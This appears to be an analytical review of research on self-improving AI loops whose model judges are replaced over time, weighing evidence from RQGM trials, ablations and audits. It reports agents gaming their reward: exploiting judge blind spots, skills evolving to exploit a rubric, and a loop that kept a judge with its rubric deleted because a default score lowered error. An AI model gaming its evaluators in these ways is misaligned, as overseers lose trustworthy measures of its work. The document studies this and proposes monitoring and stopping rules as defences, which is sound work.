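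*R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that performed similarly on three standard benchmarks for reward models. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The benchmarks may have missed a weakness in RRM-32B that training could exploit, so the result doesn't show that RRM-32B had overfitted them.

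Such failures happen partly because the test examples differ from the agent's own work. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this mismatch can make benchmark accuracy misleading. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted how well reward models picked the best of several answers, but that for training it also mattered whether the agent and the reward model came from the same model family.

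In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 92% of verdicts and another on 76 to 82%. Training against the more accurate judge led to less exploitation, but the panel still rejected some of the work that earned new credit from that judge.

The short training trials described earlier for reward models are one way to find such weaknesses before a new judge guides a whole epoch.

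## When judge and agent drift together

The mismatch between the reference examples and the agent's work can grow during a run. The search keeps the agents whose work the judge scores highly, so their work moves towards whatever the judge overrates, while the reference examples stay the same.

### How a judge passes its test and still misleads

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes the problem in search and question-answering systems. Researchers check a model judge by comparing its ranking of existing systems with a human ranking. If the two agree, engineers start building similar judges into their own systems, for instance to reorder search results, and those systems improve. But the judge must then grade systems that have already filtered their results through something like it, and the earlier check included no such systems. In Dietz's extreme case, a document counts as relevant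 whenever one ranking method puts it in the top 20, so that method gets a perfect score however bad it is.

The paper makes an argument and cites several experiments, but it doesn't report one of its own. Its most useful point is that engineers can also copy safeguards such as panels of judges, hidden labels and reworded prompts into the system, and then the safeguards no longer provide an independent check. Engineers can't copy human judgment in the same way, so Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle.

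In the RQGM, the writer and the reviewer have even more in common, since one edit to their shared workspace can change both. In the line of variants that led to the best writer, one edit added both a new reviewing standard and new rules for writing about evidence. Both changes may have been improvements, but if the standard had a blind spot, the writer would have acquired it at the same time, and the reviewer wouldn't have penalized the resulting errors.

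An outside judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how much difference this makes. Let $b(S)$ be the amount by which the training judge overrates a system $S$, and let $\lambda$ measure how strongly the outside judge shares this error. If the rest of the outside judge's error averages zero, then

$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(S_{\text{start}})\big]$$

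where both gains are expected values. Suppose an agent's true quality rises by 2 points during a run, while the judge's overrating rises by 10. The judge reports a gain of 12 points. An outside judge with $\lambda = 0.5$ reports 7, and only one with $\lambda = 0$ reports the true 2.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study by Zhou in which judges from other model families accepted the same false positives as the training judge. Their description of the study closely matches the experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, so it may not be separate evidence. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its target task.

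Outside judges can also disagree with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a rank correlation between two judges from different model families of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of outside judge could therefore reverse the conclusion on open-ended prompts. Adding more judges may not help much, since a panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

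Some blind spots arise simply because the judge sees only part of an answer. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes developers who saved money by showing their evaluators only the beginning and end of long answers. An audit found that the evaluators saw about 6% of a long report's text. An agent trained against such a judge would have no reason to keep the middle of its reports sound, and a reference set of short answers would not reveal the fault.

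The judge can also move towards the agent. *DecoEvo* describes a method that improves an agent and its grading rubric together, and warns against choosing new rubrics by the current agent's score, because a rubric can raise that score just by being easier to satisfy.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026), a post on a personal blog, illustrates the result with a small simulation. Sarr trained a tiny network to produce sequences of four symbols, with a second tiny network as its judge. Only 4,096 sequences were possible, so Sarr could calculate their true quality exactly. When the judge learned from the agent's outputs after every update, the judge's scores kept rising, but true quality hardly improved after the first round. Final quality was 1.59, compared with 1.91 when the judge was updated once for every ten agent updates and 1.61 when it never changed. The simulation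 contains no language models, so it can show how such a loop might fail but not how often real ones do.

### The DeepSWE reviewers

The RQGM's run on DeepSWE is a rare record of how promoted judges behaved on the agent's own work, because executable tests show which of the coder's patches were correct. The run made 11 replacements among 8 reviewers. The table lists the seven that followed the starting reviewer, in the order they first served. The last column is the acceptance rate for passing patches minus the rate for failing patches, which is $t + s - 1$ from earlier.

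| Reviewer | Reference score | Patches graded | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 230 | 95.6% | 100.0% | −4.4 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 39 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 150 | 94.1% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 262 | 91.6% | 83.8% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 232 | 88.9% | 81.8% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 201 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1,181 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 14.2 |

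The first six reviewers accepted nearly everything, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. Reviewer 6 had a much higher reference score than reviewer 5 but was no better than chance at judging the coder's patches.

Iacob and colleagues conclude that only the last reviewer separates failing patches from passing ones. It does show the largest gap between the two, but it achieved this by rejecting most patches of both kinds. About seven in ten of the patches it rejected had passed the tests. Its verdicts matched the test results on 46% of the patches, whereas accepting every patch would have matched on 75%. Its approval was still somewhat informative, since about 83% of the patches it accepted had passed.

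The reviewers also graded different patches. About 12% of the patches graded by the first six reviewers were failing, compared with 25% of those graded by the last. A fairer comparison uses the 337 patches that both the last reviewer and an earlier one graded. The last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches in this set, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. For passing patches, the rates were 47% and 89%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.64. The 95% interval for the drop in the acceptance rate for failing patches runs from 12 to 80 points, so the rate clearly fell, though by an uncertain amount.

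The carry-over may have been weak partly because different models wrote the patches. Two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those in the reference set, while the coder in the run used GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer that had learned to spot the typical mistakes of the reference models could miss those of GPT-6 Astra.

### What the reference scores measure

The reference scores in the table are almost certainly best-belief scores, not accuracies. Iacob and colleagues don't state the scale beside these figures, but the paper's main chart plots the 5% quantile, and the replacement rule uses the same kind of score. Most of these reviewers also score near 0.2, which would be strange for an accuracy, since random guessing would be right on half of a balanced set.

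This matters because a best-belief score rises with both the length of the record and the quality of the judge. A reviewer that accepts everything is right on half of the balanced examples. It scores 0.25 with 8 results and about 0.42 with all 114. It could reach about 0.47 under the weighted formula for runs with an adversarial pool. The last reviewer's 0.48 is hardly higher, so that score alone wouldn't show that the last reviewer could tell good patches from bad.

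The first replacement's record fits this explanation. Its score was 0.12 when it took over and 0.22 at the end of its last spell, although it accepted every failing patch it graded in the search. Developers should therefore report a judge's raw accuracy on good and bad examples, and the number of results, alongside its best-belief score.

### Why replaced reviewers came back

Seven of the 11 replacements introduced a new reviewer, and the other four brought back one that had already served. Noisy estimates or a changed criterion could explain the repeats.

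Noise is a plausible explanation because four of the first five replacements ended with scores of 0.22 and the other with 0.19. With scores that close, one or two new results can change the order. A judge could be replaced after an unlucky run of examples and return at the next handoff, even if neither judge had changed.

A changing adversarial pool could also make judges replace one another in a cycle, because each may be good at rejecting work that another accepted. Suppose judge A scores 0.625 on the reference examples and judge B scores 0.60, and the pool can add up to 0.25 to either score. When B replaces A, the new pool contains only work that A accepted, so A stays at 0.625. If B rejects 60% of that work, its total is 0.75 and A can't return. Later judge C replaces B, and the pool now contains work that B accepted. If A rejects half of it, A's total rises to 0.75, and A returns if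 C scores less.

Both causes may have contributed. Developers could tell them apart by storing the three parts of each score separately. If a judge returns because its reference part rose, the cause is probably noise, but if only its pool part rose, the criterion has changed. Either way, each return erases scores, which is another reason to require a minimum lead.

### How the adversarial pool works

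The pool adds to the judge's test what the reference set lacks, namely the agent's own work. With a pool, the RQGM scores a judge by

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r$$

where $p_+$ is the share of good reference examples that the judge accepts, $p_-$ is the share of bad ones that it rejects, and $r$ is the share of the pool that it rejects. (In practice the loop uses a best-belief estimate of each part.) Half the weight rewards accepting and half rewards rejecting, so a judge that accepts everything and a judge that rejects everything both score 0.5. If the pool had simply been added to the bad examples with equal weight for each item, rejecting everything would have become a winning strategy.

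Suppose two paper reviewers each accept 42 of the 50 good papers in the reference set and reject 38 of the 50 bad ones. Both are 80% accurate and score 0.42 + 0.19 = 0.61. The pool contains 40 machine-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted.

| | From the reference set | Pool papers rejected | From the pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.61 | 10 of 40 | 0.0625 | 0.6725 |
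| Reviewer B | 0.61 | 30 of 40 | 0.1875 | 0.7975 |

Reviewer B wins by 0.125. It could have rejected 12 more of the good reference papers, which would have lowered its accuracy on the reference set to 68%, and still won. The pool can therefore outweigh a large difference in reference-set accuracy, as well as break ties.

### Papers by people and papers by machines

The RQGM's paper run shows the pool at work. Iacob and colleagues compared reviewers on 100 human-written papers and on 100 papers from each of three machine writers. One writer came from a baseline search whose reviewer never changed, and two came from the RQGM. The acceptance rates were:

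| Reviewer | Human papers | Baseline writer | RQGM writer 1 | RQGM writer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the baseline search | 45% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| RQGM, trained with the pool | 32% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| From an earlier self-improving system | 25% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Hand-written prompt | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The baseline reviewer accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The pool-trained reviewer accepted papers from the RQGM's writers at almost the same rate as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a self-preference bias, the tendency of a model judge to favour text like its own.

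The correction is less general than that suggests. The pool-trained reviewer accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, less than a third of the rate at which it accepted human papers. The RQGM's writers had developed under the RQGM's own reviewers, which may be why they did better with this one. Accepting one writer's papers at the same rate as human papers therefore doesn't show that a reviewer treats machine-written work fairly in general. Equal rates may also be the wrong goal, since a fair reviewer would accept fewer machine-written papers if they were worse than the human ones. No person has graded the machine-written papers.

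The correction also reduced accuracy on human papers. The pool-trained reviewer was 80% accurate, compared with 84% for the RQGM reviewer it replaced and 88% for the baseline reviewer. Based on the published rates, the replaced reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 good papers and 4 of the 50 bad ones, while the pool-trained reviewer accepted 31 and 1. It accepted three fewer bad papers but also seven fewer good ones, so it was stricter on human papers as well as machine-written ones.

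Both reviewers' instructions date from early in the search, so the pool determined which line of variants won but didn't create this reviewer's standard. The replaced reviewer's instructions were to accept a coherent paper with adequate evidence "despite presentation flaws". The winner's instructions required a clear contribution and sound methods, and included the line "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone."

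### When the pool contains good work

Every output in the pool counts as bad, but the only thing known about these outputs is that the replaced judge accepted them, and some may have deserved it. If half of the papers in the pool are good, a perfect reviewer rejects only the other half and scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. A reviewer that is just as good on human papers but rejects everything a machine wrote scores 1.0. A judge can therefore score higher by recognising that a machine wrote a paper than by judging the paper's quality correctly.

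The reference set doesn't prevent this, because all its good papers are human-written, so it doesn't penalize a reviewer for rejecting good machine-written ones. The problem also grows as judges improve, because more of the work the replaced judge accepted was good, and so more of the pool's labels are wrong.

On DeepSWE, the first six replacement reviewers accepted about 1,030 patches, about 88% of which had passed the tests. Iacob and colleagues mention no filter that keeps passing patches out of the pool. If there was none, the loop rewarded reviewers mostly for rejecting correct code. That could help explain why the last reviewer rejected 65% of the passing patches, though demanding instructions alone might have had the same effect.

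Some evidence suggests that the pool helps anyway. The grader that agreed with the experts on 67.3% of proofs, mentioned earlier, came from a run with the pool, while a grader from a run without it agreed on 58.8%. The intervals overlap widely, and the comparison has only one run of each kind. The proofs that the experts marked were machine-written, so a grader that rejected all machine work would have done badly. The pool is probably safest when the reference set includes good machine-written examples like these.

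Developers can reduce the risk further by cleaning the pool. Where tests exist, the pool should contain only patches that fail them. Elsewhere, people can label a sample. If they find that a third of the accepted papers deserved acceptance, those papers should move to the good reference examples, and only the papers that people rejected should stay in the pool.

### Ten reference items and an outside audit

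Double Ratchet, a system that Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented in *Who Grades the Grader?* (July 2026), suggests that a small reference set can prevent the worst kind of drift. It improves an agent's skills together with the metric that grades them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. The search for a better metric rewards agreement with ten labelled reference items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A separate audit set, which the search never uses, provides a check.

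When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to the reference items, the metric collapsed into a detector that distinguished nothing. Removing the procedure for adding and retiring detectors didn't cause this collapse. Although there were few reference labels, they kept the metric tied to the task.

Ten items are enough to expose a useless metric but not to rank two good ones. Even a metric that agrees with all ten has a best-belief score of only 0.76. The rest of the training signal comes from consensus, which can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

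The reference items also failed to prevent gaming. On a report-writing task, the agent's skills evolved to exploit the rubric. The loop's own checks missed this, but an independent judge detected it. Zhang and colleagues then fixed the problem by adding one detector. Afterwards, a judge that knew the task compared the new reports with those from before the skills had evolved, and preferred the new ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

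### Fixed checks that overrule the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) proposes taking the final decision away from model judges. It reports on several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code grading. In one early loop, a model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 everywhere. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered ratings had been, so the loop kept the version with no rubric.

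Wahi responds with a strict order of authority. A change must first pass mechanical checks, such as whether the output has the required form. A model called the Teacher then has to approve it. After the system applies the change, it keeps it only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall:

$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

Here $M$ is the result of the mechanical checks on the change $p$, $T$ is the Teacher's verdict, and $R$ is the pass rate before and after adding $p$ to the prompt $S$. If $M$ is zero, the Teacher's approval makes no difference.

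The case for a veto is strong where a fixed rule can detect the fault, because persuasive writing can't change whether a rating is missing or a program fails its tests. On DeepSWE, giving the tests a veto would have removed the credit for the roughly 180 failing patches that the promoted reviewers accepted.

But fixed checks miss most of what a judge is meant to catch. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, one set of rules had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.33, meaning that every fault it reported was real but it missed two thirds of all faults. A rejection from such rules should be final, but a pass is only weak evidence that the work is sound. Some fixed checks are too inaccurate even to have a veto. The strict number-matching grader that Zheng and Hsu tested recognised only 26% of correct answers, so letting it overrule a model would have meant rejecting most of them.

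Fixed rules can also depend on a model judge. For the free-form contract tasks, the pass rate $R$ comes from one, so the last condition depends on the kind of judgment the scheme is designed not to rely on. Fixed code can fail too, as it did in the incident with the missing rubric, when a program filled in the 3s. Wahi's evidence is a field report, mostly from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and a model supplied the reference labels for 39 of the 54 code directories. The report is convincing evidence that such failures happen, but weaker evidence of how many the new order of authority prevents.

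A sensible compromise is to let fixed checks reject outputs but never approve them, and to use a check only after it has accepted a good sample of work known to be correct. The model judge then decides among the remaining outputs.

### Monitoring between handoffs

A handoff tests the judge at one moment, but drift happens between handoffs. In the long last epoch of a run of 12,288 evaluations, developers could check the judge after about 9,500 and 11,000 evaluations.

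Each check starts with people labelling separate random samples of the current agents' outputs, one from those the judge accepted and one from those it rejected. The labellers shouldn't know the judge's verdict or when the agent produced the work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to do this. Five of its authors practised on a separate set of examples, then labelled the same 120 samples on a three-level scale without seeing the training step, the reward or one another's labels.

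The main figure to track is the share of the judge's accepted outputs that people also accept. If it falls from 80% to 60%, two checks with about 80 accepted outputs each will usually detect the change. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290 in each. The sample of rejected outputs can be smaller, but developers still need it to see whether the judge is rejecting good work, as the last DeepSWE reviewer did.

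An outside judge can grade far more outputs than people can, so it can help developers find the outputs where human labels would be most informative. It should come from a different model family, and no part of the training loop should use its scores. Developers also need to compare its grades with human labels on the same outputs. If the outside judge keeps accepting work that people reject, it shares the training judge's blind spot, and agreement between the two judges is not evidence that either is right.

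Acceptance rates should be recorded separately for human-written work, each recent agent, and a few older agents whose outputs stay the same throughout. A difference between these sources is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove bias, since the work may also differ in quality. The human labels show whether it does. The sample should also include a few deliberately broken outputs that no sound judge would accept, such as a paper whose conclusions contradict its own results. Wahi uses a similar check for agents, planting test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

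With several measures and repeated checks, some alarms will be false. The release test in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* set its thresholds on half of a collection of data splits and tried them on the other half, where its seven measures together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. Developers can do the same with outputs from a period when nothing changed, and agree on the response to each result in advance:

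| Result of the check | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People reject much more of the accepted work, and so does the outside judge | The agent exploits the judge | Stop choosing agents by its scores and hold an early handoff |
| People reject much more of the accepted work, but the outside judge doesn't | A blind spot that both judges share | Do the same, and find another outside judge |
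| The judge accepts nearly everything, while people still see differences in quality | Saturation | Hold an early handoff with harder reference examples |
| The judge favours one source, while people don't | A preference for a style or an author | Add good and bad work from that source to the reference set |
| The judge's scores rise, but people see no improvement in two successive checks | The search has stopped making real progress | Stop the run, and return to the last agent that people judged to be better |

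The last response, stopping training, needs a firm rule because a run in which judge and agent drift together looks successful by the judge's scores. If an early handoff produces no challenger that does better than the old judge on the newly labelled outputs, developers should stop until they have a better judge or enough people to grade the work directly. Continuing with the old judge will push the agents further in the wrong direction.

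## What the published trials show

Audits and stopping rules limit the damage a bad judge can do, but they aren't evidence that replaceable judges lead to better agents. To test whether such judges help, Iacob and colleagues compared the RQGM with HGM-H, a similar search that never changes its judge. HGM-H applies the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine to HyperAgents, an earlier system whose agents edit their own code. In each comparison, the researchers ran one search of each kind and tested the resulting agents on tasks that neither search had used.

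| Task | RQGM | Fixed-judge search | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, DeepSWE | 82.1% pass | 75.0% pass | 28 tasks |
| Coding, Polyglot | 71.7% pass | 69.9% pass | 166 tasks |
| Paper writing | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | 100 papers per writer, four automated reviewers |
| Proof writing | 4.33 of 7 | 3.73 of 7 | 20 problems, three automated graders |

The RQGM leads in all four. Only one experiment repeated its searches, running five on each side, but it trained simulated robots and changed the tasks instead of the judge, so it doesn't show the effect of replacing a judge.

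### Coding

On DeepSWE, the RQGM's coder solved 23 tasks and the other coder solved 21. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap is about −14 to +29 points. Both coders attempted the same tasks, so a more sensitive paired test is possible, but a two-task gap is too small for it to help. Even if the RQGM's coder solved every task the other did plus two more, equally good coders whose results differed on only two tasks would produce a split that uneven half the time. If the coders differ on 15% of tasks, detecting a true gap of 7 points would take about 240 tasks, but the whole benchmark has 113.

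Both searches ran their coders at low reasoning effort. Iacob and colleagues then tested the same two coders at medium and high effort. The RQGM's coder solved 24 tasks at both levels, while the other coder solved 22 at medium and 23 at high. The RQGM's coder therefore kept its lead at higher effort, but these tests reused the same coders and tasks, so they add little evidence about the searches.

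In a standard coding setup, the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% of these tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, averaged over four attempts per task. The coders from both searches did better than this at low effort. At high effort, the fixed-judge coder did no better than the standard setup, and the RQGM's coder was ahead by less than one task.

On Polyglot the score was 119 tasks to 116, with an interval of about −8 to +12 points for the difference. The RQGM also reached its best coders with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer search tokens. This saving could be real, because asking a reviewer for a verdict takes less work than running a coding task and its tests, but a single search can also find a good variant early by luck.

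Neither coding result isolates the effect of replacing a judge. Executable tests guide the fixed search, while the RQGM both adds a learned code reviewer and replaces it. On DeepSWE, the RQGM also uses an adversarial pool. A third search, with tests and a reviewer that never changed, would separate the effect of having a reviewer from the effect of replacing it, but Iacob and colleagues report no such search.

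Iacob and colleagues say in their main text that the reviewer's verdicts steer the search. The verdicts probably had little effect on the winning DeepSWE coder, which appeared while the reviewers were still accepting nearly everything.

Work on the reviewer may still have helped the coder through their shared code. The first edit in the winning line of variants gave the reviewer a separate research step and the coder a new workflow based on a checklist of the task's requirements. Any such benefit would come from improving the two roles together, which doesn't require replacing the judge. The fixed-judge search also independently produced one of the winner's main changes, which let the coder add regression tests while leaving existing tests unchanged.

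In their July 2026 post, Iacob and colleagues suggest that the reviewer also notices qualities that tests miss, such as whether code is easy to maintain. The coding trials measured only whether the code passed its tests, so they provide no evidence for this.

### Paper writing

The largest difference is in paper writing, where all four reviewers accepted more papers from the RQGM's writer. One reviewer came from the RQGM itself, but excluding it hardly changes the lead, with average acceptance rates of 43.7% and 25.7%. Another came from the fixed-judge search. Excluding both gives averages of 22.5% and 6.5%, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.

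Luck in the sample of papers can't easily explain this gap. Iacob and colleagues calculate their intervals from 400 verdicts per writer, which makes the averages look more precise than they are, because the four verdicts on each paper aren't independent. Even if all four reviewers always agreed about a paper, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 6 to 31 points.

Extra searching accounts for less than 2 points of the best RQGM writer's 19-point lead over the fixed-judge writer. The best RQGM writer appeared after 221.8 million search tokens, about five times the fixed-judge writer's 42.5 million. But another RQGM writer, which appeared after 44.6 million, reached 38.8%.

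It is harder to say whether the papers are better, because all four reviewers run on GPT-5.5, the model that also writes the papers. The reviewers differ only in their instructions and code, so they may share the model's preferences. Removing the RQGM's own reviewer from the panel doesn't remove any preference they all share. Iacob and colleagues list the lack of human graders as a limitation and say that the panel measures acceptance across reviewers.

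Some of the gain may come from technical repairs. In the sequence of versions that led to the best writer, one edit stopped the writer from wrapping its continuations in a data format, another made it resume exactly where it had stopped, and a third recovered papers that still arrived in the wrong format. If a reviewer had been rejecting broken or incomplete papers, these repairs would raise acceptance without improving the research. The repairs are useful, but a simple check for complete papers might have led to them just as effectively as a series of better reviewers did.

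The choice of writer may also favor the RQGM. The panel graded the best writer from each epoch, so the RQGM had several chances to score well if Iacob and colleagues chose the writer for their headline result by its panel score.

### Proof writing

Each system wrote proofs for 20 olympiad problems, and three graders marked every proof from 0 to 7. The RQGM's average lead of 0.60 marks is about one standard error of the difference, even if each system's 60 marks are treated as independent. The three marks for the same proof tend to agree, so the published errors understate the uncertainty in each average.

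Much of the lead comes from the marks given by the RQGM's own grader. The table shows those marks separately from the other two graders' marks, using figures calculated from the published averages.

| Prover | Average mark, other two graders | Average mark, RQGM's grader | Full marks, other two graders | Full marks, RQGM's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQGM | 4.03 | 4.95 | 42.5% | 60% |
| Fixed-judge search | 3.60 | 4.00 | 45% | 45% |
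| Hand-built system | 4.08 | 4.05 | 55% | 55% |

With the other two graders, the RQGM's prover matches the hand-built system's average mark and scores 0.43 higher on average than the fixed-judge prover. But it earns full marks, the search's measure of success, slightly less often than the fixed-judge prover. The paper's claim that the RQGM beats the fixed-judge search on this measure depends on the RQGM's own grader.

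The RQGM's grader could still be right. It agreed with human marks better than the other two did, so it may correctly score good proofs that they mark too low. However, a prover that had learned the weak spots of a grader from its own search would produce the same pattern. Having experts mark the 20 proofs would help show which explanation is right.

Longer searching contributes more to the improvement in proofs than in paper writing. The RQGM prover that Iacob and colleagues compare after a similar amount of searching scored 3.73, the same as the fixed-judge prover. The higher-scoring RQGM prover appeared after 88.0 million tokens, four times as many as the fixed-judge prover needed. One of its most important edits turned off an inherited revision step by default, so the prover kept sound drafts instead of rewriting them.

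### Removing one part at a time

Ablations, which repeat a search with one part removed, show more directly what judge replacement contributes. For the paper-writing ablation, Iacob and colleagues used a cheaper model, Nemotron 3 Super, and the full budget of 12,288 evaluations. When the reviewer stayed fixed, by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, a clear case of saturation.

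Replacing reviewers probably also produced more accurate ones with this model, although selecting them using the reference examples exaggerates their lead. The pool had no detectable effect on this accuracy, which was 91.2% without the pool (52 of 57 examples) and 95.0% with it, give or take about 10 points.

In the main paper-writing searches, which used GPT-5.5, the fixed-judge search instead produced the most accurate reviewer. Its 4-point lead on 100 new papers could easily be due to chance.

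In the paper-writing ablation, each writer's acceptance rate comes from its own search's reviewer. Iacob and colleagues report no common panel for these writers, so the ablation doesn't show which search produced the best one.

In the proof-writing ablation, the graders all marked the same 548 proofs from 20 problems, and the same panel marked all the provers' work. The ablation used a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 1,024 evaluations per search, a twelfth of the main budget. Brackets show 95% intervals.

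| Search | Grader's agreement with experts | Prover's average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement and pool | 67.3% (57.6 to 76.9) | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.67) |
| Replacement, no pool | 58.8% (47.6 to 69.8) | 3.14 (2.13 to 4.20) |
| No replacement | 56.0% (44.7 to 67.2) | 2.64 (1.74 to 3.55) |
| Fixed-judge control | 65.7% (55.9 to 75.1) | 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04) |

The full system did best at both grading and proving. Its grader scored 1.6 points higher than the fixed-judge control, a difference of about nine proofs out of 548. Replacing the judge without the pool led to worse grading than the control and a proving score only 0.09 marks higher. If replacement alone had a large benefit, it should have appeared in this comparison.

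The last two rows also give a rough idea of the noise. The judge stayed fixed in both searches, and in the published algorithm a pool forms only after a replacement, so the two should have behaved much alike. Yet their graders differed by 9.7 points and their provers by 0.41 marks. The grading gap is six times the full system's lead over the control, and the proving gap is three quarters of the system's lead there. The two setups may differ in other ways, and each ran only once, but small differences in this table are clearly weak evidence.

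### What replacement itself may have contributed

The lead in paper writing with the same amount of search is the best evidence that replacement helps, but the pool might also have caused it. Iacob and colleagues attribute the lead to the pool, which they say makes the search choose reviewers that are harsher on machine-written papers. But in their records, the variant that did best across both roles has a reviewer from before the pool-trained reviewer took over. If the writer that reached 38.8% comes from that variant, as its label suggests, the pool-trained reviewer can't explain most of the lead.

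It is also unclear whether changing the judge helps in itself, or whether only the quality of the later judges matters. None of the ablations tests a search that uses the RQGM's final reviewer as its fixed judge from the start. If that search did just as well, developers could improve the judge first, then freeze it and train the agent. If it did worse, that would support the curriculum explanation favored by Iacob and colleagues, that agents learn more when standards become stricter in stages.

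Reordering the archive could help even if the new judge is no better, because the search may return to branches it had neglected. A control experiment could replace the judge on the same schedule but choose each new judge at random from those with similar reference scores. If agents still improved as much, the benefit would come from the reordering.

Chen and colleagues call a test of this kind a null control, because it keeps the loop running but removes the information that is supposed to make it work. In their October 2026 audit of papers on self-improving systems, only 17 of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving had one. They found none in the RQGM paper. (An AI model helped to assign these codes, and no person checked most of them individually.)

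### One search on each side

The published intervals measure the uncertainty in testing a finished agent, but not how different that agent might have been if the same search had run again. Two runs of the same search can end with quite different agents because early choices of which variants to copy affect everything that follows.

Examples in the audit suggest that this is a practical problem. Athanor, a system that automates model training, retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first result was higher than the average of the later ones. MedForge-RSI, which detects faked medical images, fixed its settings in advance and found that the best result from one run often did not recur in others.

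Most of the field has the same weakness. Only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the whole improvement loop and tested the results independently at least twice. Chen and colleagues rate the RQGM paper better than most on budgets because it matches the budgets of the searches it compares, which only 37% of the studies do.

Chen and colleagues' main criticism of the RQGM results is that the panels for papers and proofs include judges from the system under test. The separate calculations show that this matters a great deal for proofs and very little for papers. Chen and colleagues also point out that a fixed reference set makes it possible to compare judges, but not the work they grade. A reviewer that scores higher when tested on real papers therefore doesn't show that the writer has improved.

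The RQGM comparisons between a changing judge and a frozen one test whether changing the judge helps. They don't test whether the system has become better at improving itself, which would require running an earlier and a later version of the improving program from the same starting point.

Developers also commonly report favorable results for their own systems. Of the 26 studies in the audit that claim a better way for systems to improve, 23 report a comparison related to the claim, and 22 of those favor the new method. In one of these studies, RecurSE, a checker that changed during training did better than a frozen one, though it's unclear whether their budgets matched. The frozen-judge experiment by Chu and colleagues, described at the start, also favors a changing judge. These results make it more plausible that changing a judge can help, but they don't test the RQGM's combination of scheduled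 handoffs, reference tests and erasure.

### The developers' reply

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They report the proof results both with and without their own grader, a practice Chen and colleagues recommend. In the July post, they describe the work as early results from short searches and the wins in proof writing as narrow. They also say they had not yet tested at scale the system's central idea, that the benefit should grow over a longer series of stricter judges.

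The strongest defense of the RQGM's results is that the fixed searches had plenty of time to catch up and didn't. On DeepSWE, the fixed search found its best coder after 429 million tokens and used another 2.1 billion without finding a better one, so it wasn't short of search budget. In paper writing, the RQGM still leads at equal cost when its own reviewer is removed. The RQGM also came out ahead in all four comparisons, which would happen about one time in 16 if both kinds of search were equally good.

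The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the proof comparison was a tie at similar cost and the RQGM sometimes had more than one agent to enter. The DeepSWE result also gives little support to the idea of a benefit that grows with time, since the RQGM found its best coder early in its search.

Together, the trials are moderate evidence that replaceable judges help when no objective test exists, with paper writing as the main example. For proofs and code, the differences are too small to show which kind of search is better.

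Repeating the searches would do more to settle this than testing the same agents on more tasks. If the true gain is 7 points and the results of identical searches have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting the gain 80% of the time would take about eight searches on each side of the comparison. Iacob and colleagues have shown one way to make searches cheaper. In a separate paper-reviewing search, they kept GPT-5.5 for editing the workspace but used Nemotron 3 Ultra for the agents' work, which cut the search cost by a factor of about 13 and gave nearly the same accuracy.

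At that price, 16 searches would cost only slightly more than one did before, although the saving may be smaller for proofs or code. The first addition should be a search that uses the RQGM's final reviewer as its judge throughout. People should then grade the papers without knowing which search produced them.
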